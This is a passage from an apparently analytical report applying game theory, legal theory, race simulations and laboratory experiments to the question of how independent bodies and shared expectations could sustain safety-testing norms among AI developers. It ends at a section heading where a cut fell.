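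Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, list the features that such a body needs. Legal philosophers have long named similar features as marks of the rule of law, mainly because people need rules with these features to guide their conduct or because such rules limit a government's use of force. In this model, the buyers want these features because each has to predict what the body will condemn and whether the other buyer will act on the condemnation.

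| Feature | Why the buyers need it | What it would mean for a body that judges AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | A buyer whose complaints the rules ignore gains nothing from boycotting | The standard covers the dangers that each important customer worries about |
| Publicity | Each must know the ruling and know that the other knows it | Anyone can read the standard and the verdicts |
| One final authority | Two conflicting rulings would leave each unsure which one the other follows | A single body settles disputed cases |
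| Stability | The reward for boycotting today lies in later periods | The standard does not swing from one release to the next |
| Prospectivity and congruence | The seller can avoid only what the announced rules already condemn | Verdicts apply the standard that was in force when testing began |
| Generality | No list can cover every future case, so buyers must reason from principles or past rulings | The standard can handle abilities that nobody has tested for before |
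| Impersonal and neutral reasoning | A ruling that depends on who is judging is hard to predict | The judges have no stake in any developer |
| Public reasoning and open process | A buyer with an unusual problem must be able to explain it | Customers and developers can submit evidence |

Some of these features are better supported than others. Universality follows from the arithmetic, since a buyer whose r is zero never joins. Hadfield and Weingast argue informally for several of the others, on the grounds that they would make rulings easier to predict. They do not show how a body with these features comes into existence.

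Universality is also limited to those whose participation the boycott needs. If a third buyer's business made no difference to the seller, the rules could leave her out, and Hadfield and Weingast accept that a body serving an elite could satisfy the model while offering nothing to a peasant. A body that relied on large corporate customers to punish careless developers would have to protect those customers, but under the model it would not have to protect the public, who might suffer most from an accident.

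### A judge without police

In Hadfield and Weingast's model, buyers see every delivery but disagree about which ones are wrong. Medieval merchants mostly agreed that a man who took payment and sent rotten cloth had cheated, but a merchant meeting him at a distant fair often would not have heard about it. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast 1990) studies the Law Merchant, a body of commercial rules that private judges applied to traders before states could enforce contracts across long distances. Its main example is the Champagne Fairs, a centre of European trade in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries.

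In the model, traders never meet the same partner twice, and they don't know how a new partner has behaved before. Each deal is a prisoner's dilemma. Without some source of information about past behavior, everyone cheats, because no future partner will find out.

The judge supplies just enough information to change that. Before a deal, each trader can pay the judge a fee to learn whether the other has an unpaid judgment. If both have asked and neither has one, they trade honestly. A trader who is then cheated can complain, at a cost, and the judge awards damages against the cheat. The judge cannot force the cheat to pay, but he records the unpaid debt, and the next trader who asks about the cheat will refuse to deal honestly with him. The cheat pays the damages because paying restores his access to every future partner.

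Most of the benefit of deterring cheats goes to other people, but the system gives a trader two private reasons to buy this information. He can complain to the judge about a deal only if he asked for the information beforehand, and his partner can see whether he asked. If he didn't, the partner expects the trade to be dishonest and does not deal honestly with him. Paying the fee therefore gets him an honest deal today and also keeps the records in use.

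The damages must cost the cheat at least what he gained by cheating and repay the victim for the trouble of complaining, but they must not exceed what future trade is worth to the cheat, or he will leave without paying. Milgrom and colleagues show that these conditions can hold even when cheating is very profitable and enforcement is costly. In one of their examples, cheating brings seven times the profit of an honest deal, the judge's fee takes a third of that honest profit, a complaint costs three times the honest profit, and half of any damages paid is lost before reaching the victim. Honest trade survives if traders' discount factor is at least 0.9. If an honest deal earns a profit of 1, a cheat gains an extra 6. Future honest trade earns two-thirds per deal after fees, which is worth 6 in total at a discount factor of 0.9. A less patient trader would value future trade at less than 6,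 so he would cheat and refuse to pay damages.

Expectations matter as much here as in the assurance game, because the judge makes honest trade possible but does not guarantee it. If no trader expected others to consult the judge, none would pay the fee, no cheat would pay damages, and universal cheating would be self-enforcing.

The judge may also be dishonest. Milgrom and colleagues consider one who threatens to report a false debt unless an honest trader pays him a bribe. Traders can resist if each expects that paying once will lead to demands at every later deal. When they refuse, the judge gains nothing from the threat and loses his fee. They found it harder to stop a judge from taking bribes to hide a real debt, because he and the cheat both gain, and they do not solve this problem in their model.

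Milgrom and colleagues also do not claim to have described the fairs exactly. Merchants at the fairs did not have to ask about each partner, because the organisers refused entry to anyone not in good standing. Milgrom and colleagues also doubt that private judges could enforce agreements as cheaply as states later did, since a state that can seize a debtor's goods spares every trader the judge's fee. In their view, honest trade was already possible before states took over enforcement, and states took over because they made it cheaper.

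### Law as a shared signal, and law as nothing but beliefs

The buyers and the merchants both use a public statement to predict one another. In *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, the legal scholar Richard McAdams (2000) argues that ordinary laws often work the same way. He builds on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, an option that stands out so clearly that each person expects the others to choose it. When Schelling asked people where and when they would meet someone in New York if they had made no arrangement, more than half named Grand Central Station and almost all named noon.

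A law can make an option stand out. If drivers had no custom about which side of the road to use, an official announcement to drive on the right would lead each driver to expect the others to do so. Driving on the left would then be dangerous even if nobody punished it. McAdams cites an experiment in which pairs of players had to match each other's choice among three equally good options. When the experimenters suggested one option, the rate of matching rose from 40 to 98 per cent. McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, found that players can follow a signal even when they know that a random device picked the outcome it highlights.

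McAdams distinguishes coordination, which needs only the right expectations, from cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, which needs different payoffs. An official standard of six weeks' testing could therefore be enough by itself only where the only firm to skip testing earns 6, and only if the standard raised each firm's trust above 0.6.

An outsider's announcement has one advantage over a rival's promise. A firm that intends to skip testing still wants its rival to test, because it then earns 6 instead of 3, so its promises to test are suspect. A standard-setter with no product to sell does not have that motive. McAdams notes that private bodies can create focal points too. Government usually has the advantage because its rules are well publicised and people don't receive several competing versions of them.

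McAdams treats this as one effect of law among several. He accepts that sanctions matter and does not claim that expectations matter more. In *The republic of beliefs*, the economist Kaushik Basu goes further and makes beliefs central to explaining why any law works. In *Why some laws are obeyed, and some are almost ignored*, he asks why putting "ink on paper" should change anybody's behaviour. Drivers slow down when a government announces a speed limit, although their cars and the roads have not changed. Fear of a fine, the usual explanation, does not fully explain this, because the police officer who would impose the fine also has choices and could have stopped drivers and demanded money before the law existed. *Law and society rely upon a 'Republic of Belief'* (Kelley, 2018) reports Basu's conclusion that a law leaves the underlying game unchanged and alters only what people, including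 officials, believe about each other.

Basu illustrates his point in his lecture slides with a game in which two citizens face a prisoner's dilemma and an official decides whether to fine those who break the rule.

| | Official ignores breaches | Official fines breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Both citizens comply | 7 each; official 0 | 7 each; official 1 |
| One complies, one breaks the rule | 1 for the complier, 8 for the other; official 2 | 1 for the complier, 6 for the other; official 1 |
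| Both break the rule | 2 each; official 2 | 0 each; official 1 |

If the citizens expect fines, each does best by complying, and if they all comply, the official does best by being ready to fine violators. If they expect the official to ignore violations, each does best by breaking the rule, and the official then does best by ignoring the violations. Both outcomes are self-enforcing. A new law doesn't change the payoffs, but it may persuade the citizens and the official to expect compliance and enforcement.

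McAdams could accept an f of 1 as a fact about the law, but for Basu it is a belief about what an official will do, and f falls if firms lose that belief. Basu's view explains why the same statute can be effective in one country and useless in another. Mitu Gulati, a legal scholar reviewing McAdams's later work, observes that drivers in his hometown in India treat a stop sign as little more than a suggestion, and that someone who stopped might well cause an accident.

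The official in Basu's game has only a weak reason to punish. If he could decide after watching the citizens, he would let every breach pass, because ignoring one earns him 2 and fining it earns him 1. The citizens would foresee this, and the good outcome would disappear. The game shows that announcing a law is not enough if its enforcers would rather not punish a breach once it happens, though it is only a classroom example, and a longer version could give the official a reputation to protect. Hadfield and Weingast's buyers have a stronger reason to punish, since they lose their own protection if they let a breach pass.

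In *Richard McAdams' The Expressive Powers of Law*, the legal scholar Eric Posner raises the more general doubt that game theory is better at showing that cooperation is consistent with rational behaviour than at showing that rational behaviour leads to it. Each of these models has at least one other possible outcome, in which everyone ignores the judge or the law. *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* concedes that the theory is also hard to test against real laws, because the effect it predicts is very difficult to isolate in the field.

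### When a sanction is bad news

Most enforcement depends on reports from people who see a breach. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Matthew Jackson published a model based on this in 2017. People choose how to behave and are then paired with partners. A partner who obeys the law has a reason to report one who breaks it, while a partner who is also breaking it stays quiet. If a law forbids only unusual conduct, most people obey it and report those who don't. If it forbids what most people do, they break it, and each can expect to get away with it because few are left to report them. Raising the fine does not reliably help, and a law far from prevailing behaviour can lead to worse behaviour than a milder one would. Tightening the law in small steps can succeed where a single large step fails, because after each small step most people still obey the law and report those who don't.

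In AI development, the people likely to report a breach are a company's own staff, contractors and customers. They would support a rule requiring six weeks of testing if most companies already tested for five. If most tested for only one, nearly all the engineers who might report a breach would work at companies that were also breaking the rule.

A new sanction may also reveal information that people lacked. In a 2007 model by the economist Dirk Sliwka, an employer knows better than a new hire how fair-minded the other workers are. Some workers follow whatever standard they believe prevails. If the employer monitors them closely or pays strictly by results, they learn that he expects selfishness and become selfish too, whereas if he trusts them, they learn that he has confidence in their colleagues and behave fairly. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole applied similar reasoning to lawmakers in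 a 2011 working paper. A government that knows more than its citizens about how people behave reveals some of that knowledge when it chooses a penalty, and a harsh penalty can suggest that few people would do the right thing without it.

In the six-week case, suppose firms think there is a 75 per cent chance that they belong to a careful industry, in which a rival tests with probability 0.9, and otherwise to a careless one, in which it tests with probability 0.1. Their trust is then 0.7. The regulator knows which kind of industry it is, and always introduces the penalty in a careless industry but only one time in nine in a careful one. When the penalty arrives, firms lower their estimate that the industry is careful from 75 per cent to 25 per cent, and trust falls to 0.3, below the new threshold of 0.4. If the regulator had introduced the penalty more than one time in five in careful industries,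 trust would have stayed above the threshold and testing would have survived. If it introduced the penalty equally often in both, firms would learn nothing from it and trust would stay at 0.7.

This calculation treats the rival's habits as fixed, but the rival also reads the news and faces the penalty. Both effects then become self-reinforcing, because a firm trusts its rival more when it knows the rival has become more afraid of the penalty, and less when it knows the rival has lost confidence.

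A law can also convey good news about what others believe. The University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?* describes a second theory from McAdams, in which law changes behaviour by signalling new information and beliefs. A rule that passes with wide support may raise managers' normative expectations by showing them that their counterparts also think models ought to be tested. Bénabou and Tirole likewise find that a lawmaker sometimes does better by strengthening a penalty.

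Enforcement should raise expected compliance when firms believe that their rivals will actually be penalised for breaches, and when they can attribute the penalty's introduction to something other than bad behaviour. A regulator might introduce it because models have become more dangerous, because a date fixed years before has arrived, or because firms that already comply have asked for it. Expected compliance is likely to fall when the regulator knows more than the firms do about how many comply, acts only after discovering widespread breaches, and sets a penalty too weak to make up for the lost trust. Firms that already know how many of their rivals skip tests would learn little bad news from a new penalty. Experimenters have looked for these effects by adding and removing sanctions in the laboratory.

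### A body that only declares whether a model was tested

Suppose a body with no power to fine developers or block releases declares whether each new model has been adequately tested. If two large customers both respond to a failing declaration by boycotting the developer, it loses 2, while a boycott by only one has a negligible effect. If the body is always right and firms believe there is a probability q that both customers will boycott, the expected penalty for skipping testing is 2q. When a firm that skips testing alone earns 6 and trust is 0.5, a q of 0.25 is enough to bring about testing.

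The penalty weakens both when the body misses firms that skip testing and when it condemns firms that test. If it condemns 80 per cent of the firms that skip and 10 per cent of those that test, skipping raises a firm's chance of being condemned by only 70 percentage points. The expected penalty falls to 1.4q, and q must be at least 0.36. A body that condemned both kinds of firm equally often would give firms no reason to test, however angrily customers reacted to its verdicts.

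If a firm earns 10 by skipping testing while its rival tests, such a body can achieve very little. Even if its verdicts are always correct and customers are certain to act on them, the penalty of 2 only just makes testing worthwhile for a firm that is certain its rival will test. The body would need more customers, or insurers and investors as well, to act on its declarations.

The body could also raise trust directly by announcing when a developer has handed over its model and begun the six-week wait. The rival would then know about the wait while still deciding about its own, whereas a verdict published after both models are out comes too late for that round. The firms would depend less on guesses about each other, so a smaller penalty would be enough.

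The first verdicts are the riskiest. If four of six developers failed, the other two would learn that their trust had been misplaced, and customers with no adequately tested alternative could hardly boycott those that failed. One option, based on Acemoglu and Jackson's model, is to start with a standard that most developers already meet and tighten it later. But the early standard would change little and might miss serious dangers. Repeated tightening would also be a problem for the buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model, who need a stable standard, unless the body published the whole schedule at the start.

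The testing body also needs an income. The medieval judge in the model of Milgrom and colleagues lives on fees from traders who want to know whom they can trust, and he loses those fees if he invents debts. A testing body paid by developers would be closer to the case their model leaves unsolved, because a developer that had skipped its tests would be willing to pay for a favourable verdict. Fees from customers would give the body a reason to find the failures, provided that customers could not read a verdict for free once someone else had paid for it. But the verdict has to be public for the boycott to work, so customers would probably have to subscribe, or insurers would have to pay for them.

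## Simulations of races and of artificial agents that learn rules

Posner doubted that game theory could show how rational people come to cooperate, as opposed to showing that they could continue to cooperate. Simulations address part of that doubt by starting from a mixture of behaviours and tracking, step by step, how the mixture changes.

In an evolutionary simulation, each member of a population has a fixed strategy, such as always testing. Members meet in pairs, and each earns what its strategy earns on average against the others. One member then compares its earnings with those of another, chosen at random, and may copy the other's strategy. The larger the other's advantage, the more likely the first member is to copy. Occasionally a member switches to a random strategy instead. Researchers repeat these steps many times, or calculate their long-run result, and report how much time the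 population spends on each strategy.

In a simulation of 100 firms in the six-week case where a lone skipper earns 6, testing spreads if more than 61 firms test and dies out if fewer do. The threshold is again about 0.6, but here it is the share of firms that test rather than a firm's belief about its rivals. Random switches can move the population past this threshold, but that takes 61 switches when every firm skips and only 39 when every firm tests, so in the long run the firms mostly skip. Imitation thus leads to the risk-dominant outcome, as in the global-games argument, even though the simulated firms have no beliefs about their rivals.

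So the result doesn't depend on managers reasoning cleverly about each other. But a simulated firm reacts to what strategies have already earned, whereas a real firm may change course because a rival's announcement has changed its expectations. These simulations can show which payoffs and habits are enough to produce a norm, but not whether a change in expectations would produce one.

### Pledges in a simulated race

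In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) simulate races between two developers, using a model introduced in *To regulate or not* (2019). A race lasts about 100 rounds. A developer that plays safe moves at speed 1 and pays 1 per round, while an unsafe one moves at speed 1.5 and pays nothing. The two split a market worth 4 per round in proportion to their speeds, and the first to finish wins a prize of 10,000, which they share if they tie. A developer that has played unsafe throughout may suffer a disaster and lose everything it earned.

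The probability of disaster determines which game the developers are in. The formulas of Han and colleagues give these average payoffs per round:

| | Disaster risk 0.1 | Disaster risk 0.5 | Disaster risk 0.7 | Disaster risk 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 51 each | 51 each | 51 each | 51 each |
| Safe, rival unsafe | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe, rival safe | 137 | 76 | 46 | 15 |
| Both unsafe | 69 each | 39 each | 23 each | 8 each |
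| Type of game | Both prefer racing | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game, threshold 0.81 | Assurance game, threshold 0.17 |
| Imitation alone leads to | Unsafe play | Unsafe play | Unsafe play | Safe play |

Without pledges or punishment, the population almost always plays unsafe if the risk is below about 0.78 and almost always plays safe if it is higher. Between 0.33 and 0.78, the developers would all earn more if they all played safe. Below 0.33, they earn more by playing unsafe.

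Han and colleagues then let developers offer each other a pledge to play safe, which takes effect only if both offer it. There are five strategies:

| Strategy | Offers the pledge? | Plays if both pledged | Plays if there is no pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing pledger | Yes | Safe, and punishes a cheat | Unsafe |
| Lenient pledger | Yes | Safe | Unsafe |
| Cheat | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Open risk-taker | No | (no pledge possible) | Unsafe |
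| Unconditionally safe developer | No | (no pledge possible) | Safe |

At a risk of 0.5, two pledgers who keep their word earn 51 each, minus a small cost for making the pledge. A pledger who meets an open risk-taker also plays unsafe, so both earn 39. The pledger is therefore never left as the only safe developer, a position that earns 0.6. It needs to be confident only that a rival who has joined will keep its word, not that the rival will join.

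Punishment has to supply that confidence. It slows the cheat by 1, from 1.5 to 0.5, but it also slows the punisher. If punishing slows the punisher by 0.3, the punisher still moves at 0.7 and overtakes the cheat. If it slows the punisher by 1, the punisher stops while the cheat keeps going, and Han and colleagues find that some cheats can then survive. In both cases, though, punishing pledgers are the most common type in the lower part of the risk range between 0.33 and 0.78. Above that, unconditionally safe developers take over, and at low risks open risk-takers do.

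Han and colleagues compare this with a version in which nobody can pledge and punishers punish anyone who plays unsafe. If punishment is expensive, unsafe play remains common across much of the range where everyone would gain from safety. If it is cheap, safe play also spreads into much of the low-risk range, where it reduces developers' earnings. At a risk of 0.1, each earns 51 instead of 69. Punishing only those who pledged avoids this loss, because developers who refuse the pledge can race without being punished. A regulator could also avoid it by punishing only when the risk is high, but Han and colleagues point out that regulators often can't estimate the risk of a new technology until it is in wide use.

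Replacing the punishing rival with an outside institution gives similar results. The institution slows down either all unsafe developers or only those who broke a pledge, and slowing only the pledge-breakers again does better overall. Cutting speed by 0.5 instead of 1 discourages less of the profitable racing at low risk but also achieves less safety in the middle range of risk.

The argument against punishing all risk-taking depends heavily on the model's assumption that in a disaster the developer loses its own earnings and the public loses nothing. At a risk of 0.1, two racing developers together earn about 37 more per round than two safe ones. If their racing harmed outsiders by more than that amount per round on average, it would do more harm than good. They would still go unpunished under the pledge system, because they had promised nothing.

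The pledges are also stronger than a public statement of good intentions. Partners always notice a breach, and Han and colleagues suggest enforcing the agreement with legal contracts. The simulated population also learns how dangerous racing is by repeating the race and copying the survivors. An industry facing its first serious disaster would have no such record to learn from.

### Later models, and people in the same race

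Newer papers in this line add outsiders who can put pressure on developers. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), news coverage damages the reputation of careless developers, and users decide whether to adopt their products. Coverage can lead to safe development, but not if the reporting is too unreliable, or if following the news or making products safe costs too much. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users choose how often to monitor a developer they deal with repeatedly, and unsafe developers persist or even dominate when penalties are weak. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) describes simulations in which some developers have far more connections than others, which reduces both the conflict between private and collective interest and the need for regulation.

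None of these papers takes its payoffs from a real industry. The 2026 review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* criticises models of AI races for concentrating on winner-takes-all contests and leaving out the social context of development.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) provide a partial check in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, in which 338 people played a short version of the race online. The payoffs in each round were the same as in the pledge model, before counting the prize and the risk of disaster. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, and a player's own risk rose with the share of rounds in which they played unsafe. The researchers also built an evolutionary model of this race with four kinds of developer. One always plays safe, one always plays unsafe, and two copy the rival's last move, with one starting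 safe and the other unsafe.

According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), this model with its standard settings predicts unsafe play at rates of 99.2 per cent when the risk is low, 98.0 per cent when it is medium and 1.9 per cent when it is high. By contrast, people's unsafe play did not differ significantly between maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent, the comparison that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance.

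The model fits people best when imitation is very weak. With the standard settings, a player almost always copies someone whose strategy earns 5 points more, but with the best-fitting settings, the chance is about 51 per cent. Han and colleagues tested their pledge model only with much stronger imitation. That model's boundaries between safe and unsafe play are therefore probably too sharp for human decision-makers, even if pledges do help in the way it describes.

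The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous choice. For a player who had just played safe and was level in the race, the odds of playing unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. Conditional compliance would produce this pattern. However, Fernández Domingos and Han found it in exploratory analyses after their planned hypotheses had failed, and they caution against concluding that one move affected the next.

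Language models, the programs behind chatbots, cannot easily replace human players in these games. In a pilot reported in *Humans Are More Diverse*, a Qwen model never played unsafe at any of the three risk levels when the instructions described a technology race. When the instructions described other scenarios with the same payoffs, it played unsafe up to about a third of the time.

### Agents that have to learn how to punish

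In the race models, every developer knows how to punish, and punishing takes a single move. *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2021) drops that assumption. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually favours those that bring it more reward. The set-up resembles the model that Gillian Hadfield, one of the researchers, developed with Weingast, because a central scheme defines what is wrong and the agents do all the punishing.

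Eight agents at a time moved around a small grid and ate berries of 24 colours, worth 4 points each. One colour was poisonous. Eating it reduced the value of every later berry to 1 point, but only after a delay of 100 steps, and by then an agent had little chance of working out which berry had caused this. Agents could also fire a beam at each other. The agent that fired normally lost 20 points and the target lost 35.

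The researchers compared three sets of rules. The first forbade nothing. Under the second, an agent that ate the poisonous berry appeared to the others in a different colour, and any agent that hit it with the beam gained 15 points instead of losing 20. The third also applied this rule to one harmless berry. The researchers call this added prohibition, which has no direct benefit, a silly rule. They tracked how long agents stayed poisoned, how often they punished offenders and innocent agents, and the group's total reward.

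Without a rule, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. They did learn when a rule banned it, and they spent even less time poisoned when a second, "silly" rule also banned a harmless berry. But the silly rule raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training, because agents gave up the harmless berry and each punishment took 20 points from the group.

Köster and colleagues attribute this to practice. Agents use the same skill to catch and hit an offender whichever rule it broke, but they must learn to avoid each forbidden berry separately. A second rule produces more offences early on, so agents get better at punishing sooner. Quick and reliable punishment then makes it easier to learn what to avoid. Consistent with this, among the 15 populations that had only the useful rule, those that punished more in early training tended to spend less time poisoned later (a correlation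 of −0.79). With both rules, the correlation was weaker (−0.50) and narrowly missed statistical significance.

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, also found that some populations without the silly rule relapsed into punishing innocent agents. The rule tended to help more with more players, more kinds of berry or a longer delay before the poison took effect, though the benefit did not rise steadily with any of these.

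This explanation applies only partly to firms. A large customer already knows how to cancel a contract, but may well need practice judging whether a developer's tests were adequate. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) gives a different reason for silly rules, which fits firms better because it concerns expectations. Members of a group can't be sure that enough others are willing to punish, and minor rules give them more occasions to find out. Developers release major models only a few times a year, so a minor rule that applied every month, such as a common format for safety reports, could show them sooner whether customers still reacted to breaches.

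The researchers supplied the rules, so the study doesn't explain where rules come from. They also rewarded agents for punishing offenders, whereas Hadfield and Weingast's buyers have to give up a period's trade to punish. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) object that game theory requires a modeller to know, or assume, how everyone's choices combine into payoffs. Their own method lets agents discover those consequences, but a modeller still has to choose how many points a berry or a hit is worth.

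### Conventions among language models

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studies agents that get no rule from outside. The researchers ran groups of 24 copies of a language model and paired them at random. Each copy picked a name from a list of ten letters. Both copies in a pair gained 100 points if they picked the same letter and lost 50 if they did not. A copy could see only its own last five encounters, and the instructions did not mention a larger group.

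Every group settled on a single name, usually within about 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 copies also settled on one. One name often won in more groups than the others did. When the only options were the letters Q and M, copies of Llama 3 had no significant preference at the start, but all 40 groups settled on M. The preference emerged from how the copies responded to their first few successes and failures.

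Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents that always used the other name and looked for the smallest number that could convert a group already in full agreement.

| Model | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10 of 24 (42%) | None; the group switched by itself |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
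| Llama 2 70B | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Experiments with people have found a tipping point of about 25 per cent, but the figure differed among the models, all from 2023 and 2024. Both names earned the same reward, so an agent that knew how common each was would switch once more than half of its partners used the other name. Most of these groups switched well before that point, probably because the agents' memories were so short that a few recent failures had a large effect. The percentages therefore depend on how each model responds to its recent history, and do not indicate how many developers it would take to change an industry's habits.

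No agent in the experiment gains by picking a different name from the one its partner picks, so the results apply mainly to the part of a testing rule that is pure convention, such as the exact length of the wait.

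## Laboratory experiments on compliance, sanctions and beliefs about others

Experiments with people can test whether a change in expectations alone changes behaviour, which simulations of imitating firms could not. The experimenter sets the payoffs, gives two groups of players different information about the other players, and compares the groups' choices. The drawback is that the players are mostly students or online workers with a few dollars at stake.

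### What others do and what they approve of

In *Do the right thing*, Bicchieri and Xiao (2007) studied which of the two expectations matters more when they conflict. In their dictator game, one player, the dictator, divided $10 and the other had to accept the result. The dictator could keep $9, $8, $6, $5 or less. Before choosing, some dictators read that 60 per cent of the players in an earlier session had shared roughly equally, and others read that 60 per cent had kept $8 or $9. Other groups read the same percentages, but for what earlier players had said one should do. Some dictators read two messages that contradicted each other. All the messages were true, because the researchers had picked sessions that fitted them.

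The messages changed both what dictators believed about others and what they gave. *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices* (Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang, 2014) reports that a dictator who expected 50 per cent of the others to share fairly was about 6 per cent more likely to do so than one who expected 45 per cent. When dictators' beliefs about what other dictators did conflicted with their beliefs about what those others approved of, the beliefs about behaviour predicted their choices. A later version of *Do the Right Thing* specifies that beliefs about approval had no significant effect once the analysis accounted for beliefs about behaviour.

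This result is less firm than it looks. Raihani and McAuliffe (2014), in *Dictator Game Giving*, point out that the share of fair divisions was the same in the two contradictory treatments, where dictators read either that most people share but recommend selfishness or the reverse. If news of others' behaviour simply outweighed news of their opinions, the first group should have been more generous. Behaviour appeared to matter more only in the analysis of measured beliefs, which the researchers had not assigned at random. Someone who already intends to share may expect others to share for that reason.

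Raihani and McAuliffe ran their own test online with 1,200 dictators, who each had $1 to divide. Some read that most players give at least a stated amount, either 20 or 50 cents. Others read that "it is suggested" that they give at least 20 or 50 cents. Two control groups read an irrelevant sentence about the ages of online workers. Compared with the corresponding control group, the suggestion multiplied the odds of giving at least 50 cents by about 2.6. The statement about what most players give multiplied those odds by about 1.4, an increase that could have been due to chance.

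The two control groups also differed. In one, 48 per cent gave at least half, compared with 38 per cent in the other, although the groups differed only in which irrelevant numbers they had read. A gap of ten points can therefore arise in this experiment without any meaningful difference in what participants read. The suggestion to give 50 cents had an effect about twice that size.

These findings do not directly contradict Bicchieri and Xiao's, because the suggestion seemed to come from the experimenters rather than from other dictators. Raihani and McAuliffe think players may have treated the experimenters as an authority with nothing to gain. Players could also follow the suggestion without believing anything about others, whereas a statement about what most players give could influence them only if they believed it. For developers, the suggestion is closer to a recommendation from an independent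 standard-setter than to information about what rivals' managers think.

Other people's opinions can matter too when nothing contradicts them. D'Adda, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2019), in *Partial Norms*, gave dictators €10 and doubled whatever they passed on, so the fair gift was no longer obvious. Giving about €3 left both players with the same amount, giving €5 split the original money equally, and giving all €10 created the largest total. Before playing, everyone saw an earlier group's answers about what a dictator ought to give. Players who saw answers with a lower average gave less. Players who saw answers with the same average but more disagreement gave about the same on average, but their gifts varied more.

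The lower average also changed what people expected dictators to do, though by less than it changed their beliefs about others' opinions. This is hard to avoid, because people infer one from the other. *Partial Norms* therefore shows that news about opinions affects behaviour, but it cannot fully separate the effect of beliefs about opinions from the effect of expectations about behaviour. Its result on disagreement is also relevant to the six-week case. If half the industry thinks four weeks of testing are enough and half thinks eight, publishing an average of six may do little to align firms.

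*Norms and anti-coordination* (Guarnieri and Spadoni, 2024) found that people followed the behaviour they expected of others even when doing so cost them money. Three players each decided whether to stay at home or go out to a place that was too small for all of them. Staying at home earned £0.20. Going out earned £0.40 if at most two went and nothing if all three did. A player who expected the others to stay at home would have earned more by going out, but players tended to do what they expected most people to do. Their beliefs about what others approved of did not guide their choices, but there was no clear shared view to follow, since 82 players thought that most people approved of one choice and 80 thought that most approved of the other.

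### Why one free rider can spoil a group

The public goods game is a prisoner's dilemma for more than two players. *The influence of empirical and normative expectations on cooperation* (Kölle and Quercia, 2021) uses a version in which each of four players gets 20 tokens and can put any number of them into a shared project. The experimenters double the tokens in the project and divide them equally among the four. If everyone gives everything, each ends up with 40 tokens, and if nobody gives anything, each keeps 20. If one player gives nothing while the other three give everything, that player gets 50 and the others get 30 each.

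Players decided how much to give in two ways. In one, they all chose at once without seeing what the others gave. In the other, they filled in a table stating how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three. Participants who did not play rated how appropriate each contribution was and earned money for correctly guessing what players did. The two experiments had 243 participants in total.

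When players chose without seeing the others' contributions, the observers considered giving everything most appropriate but correctly expected players to give only about half. When players could respond to the others' contributions, the observers thought it right to match them and largely expected players to do so. Ratings of what was appropriate helped predict players' behaviour in the second case but not, on average, in the first. Similarly, agreement that every firm ought to test for six weeks could have little effect on what firms do if each expected its rivals to stop after three.

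The table comes from an experiment with 44 students in Zurich, which Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr published in 2001. Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. About 30 per cent were free riders, who gave nothing whatever the others did. Another 14 per cent gave more as the others' average rose to about half of the tokens, then gave less as it rose further. Christian Thöni and Stefan Volk reviewed 17 replications in 2018 and found somewhat more cooperation, with about 60 per cent conditional cooperators and 20 per cent free riders.

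Even one free rider can gradually destroy cooperation in such a group. Suppose three conditional cooperators and one free rider play repeatedly, and each cooperator gives the average of what the other three gave in the previous round. The cooperators start by giving 20 tokens each. Each sees two players who gave 20 and one who gave nothing, an average of 13.3, and gives that amount in the second round. In the third round, each gives 8.9. The cooperators' contributions shrink by a third every round, although none of them wants to take advantage of anyone.

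| Tokens given by each cooperator | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One free rider in a group of four | 20 | 13.3 | 8.9 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| One free rider in a group of six | 20 | 16 | 12.8 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| No free rider, but each gives 90% of the others' average | 20 | 18 | 16.2 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| One free rider in a group of four, and the rest give 90% of the others' average | 20 | 12 | 7.2 | 2.6 | 0.2 |

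The third row matters because most conditional cooperators in these experiments give slightly less than the others do. In 2010 Fischbacher and Gächter used players' tables and beliefs to simulate how contributions change over time. They concluded that cooperation declines mainly because most people prefer to give a little less than others, and that a group can end in general free riding even if most of its members are not selfish.

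Developers are not a random sample of students, but cooperation in a small group depends heavily on who is in it. If 20 per cent of firms were free riders, an industry of six firms drawn at random would have only a 26 per cent chance of containing none. The decline in contributions also depends on cooperators having no way to respond to a free rider except by giving less, which hurts the other cooperators just as much. Firms would not face this problem if inspectors told them which firm had skipped its tests.

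### Doing what others expect when nobody can tell

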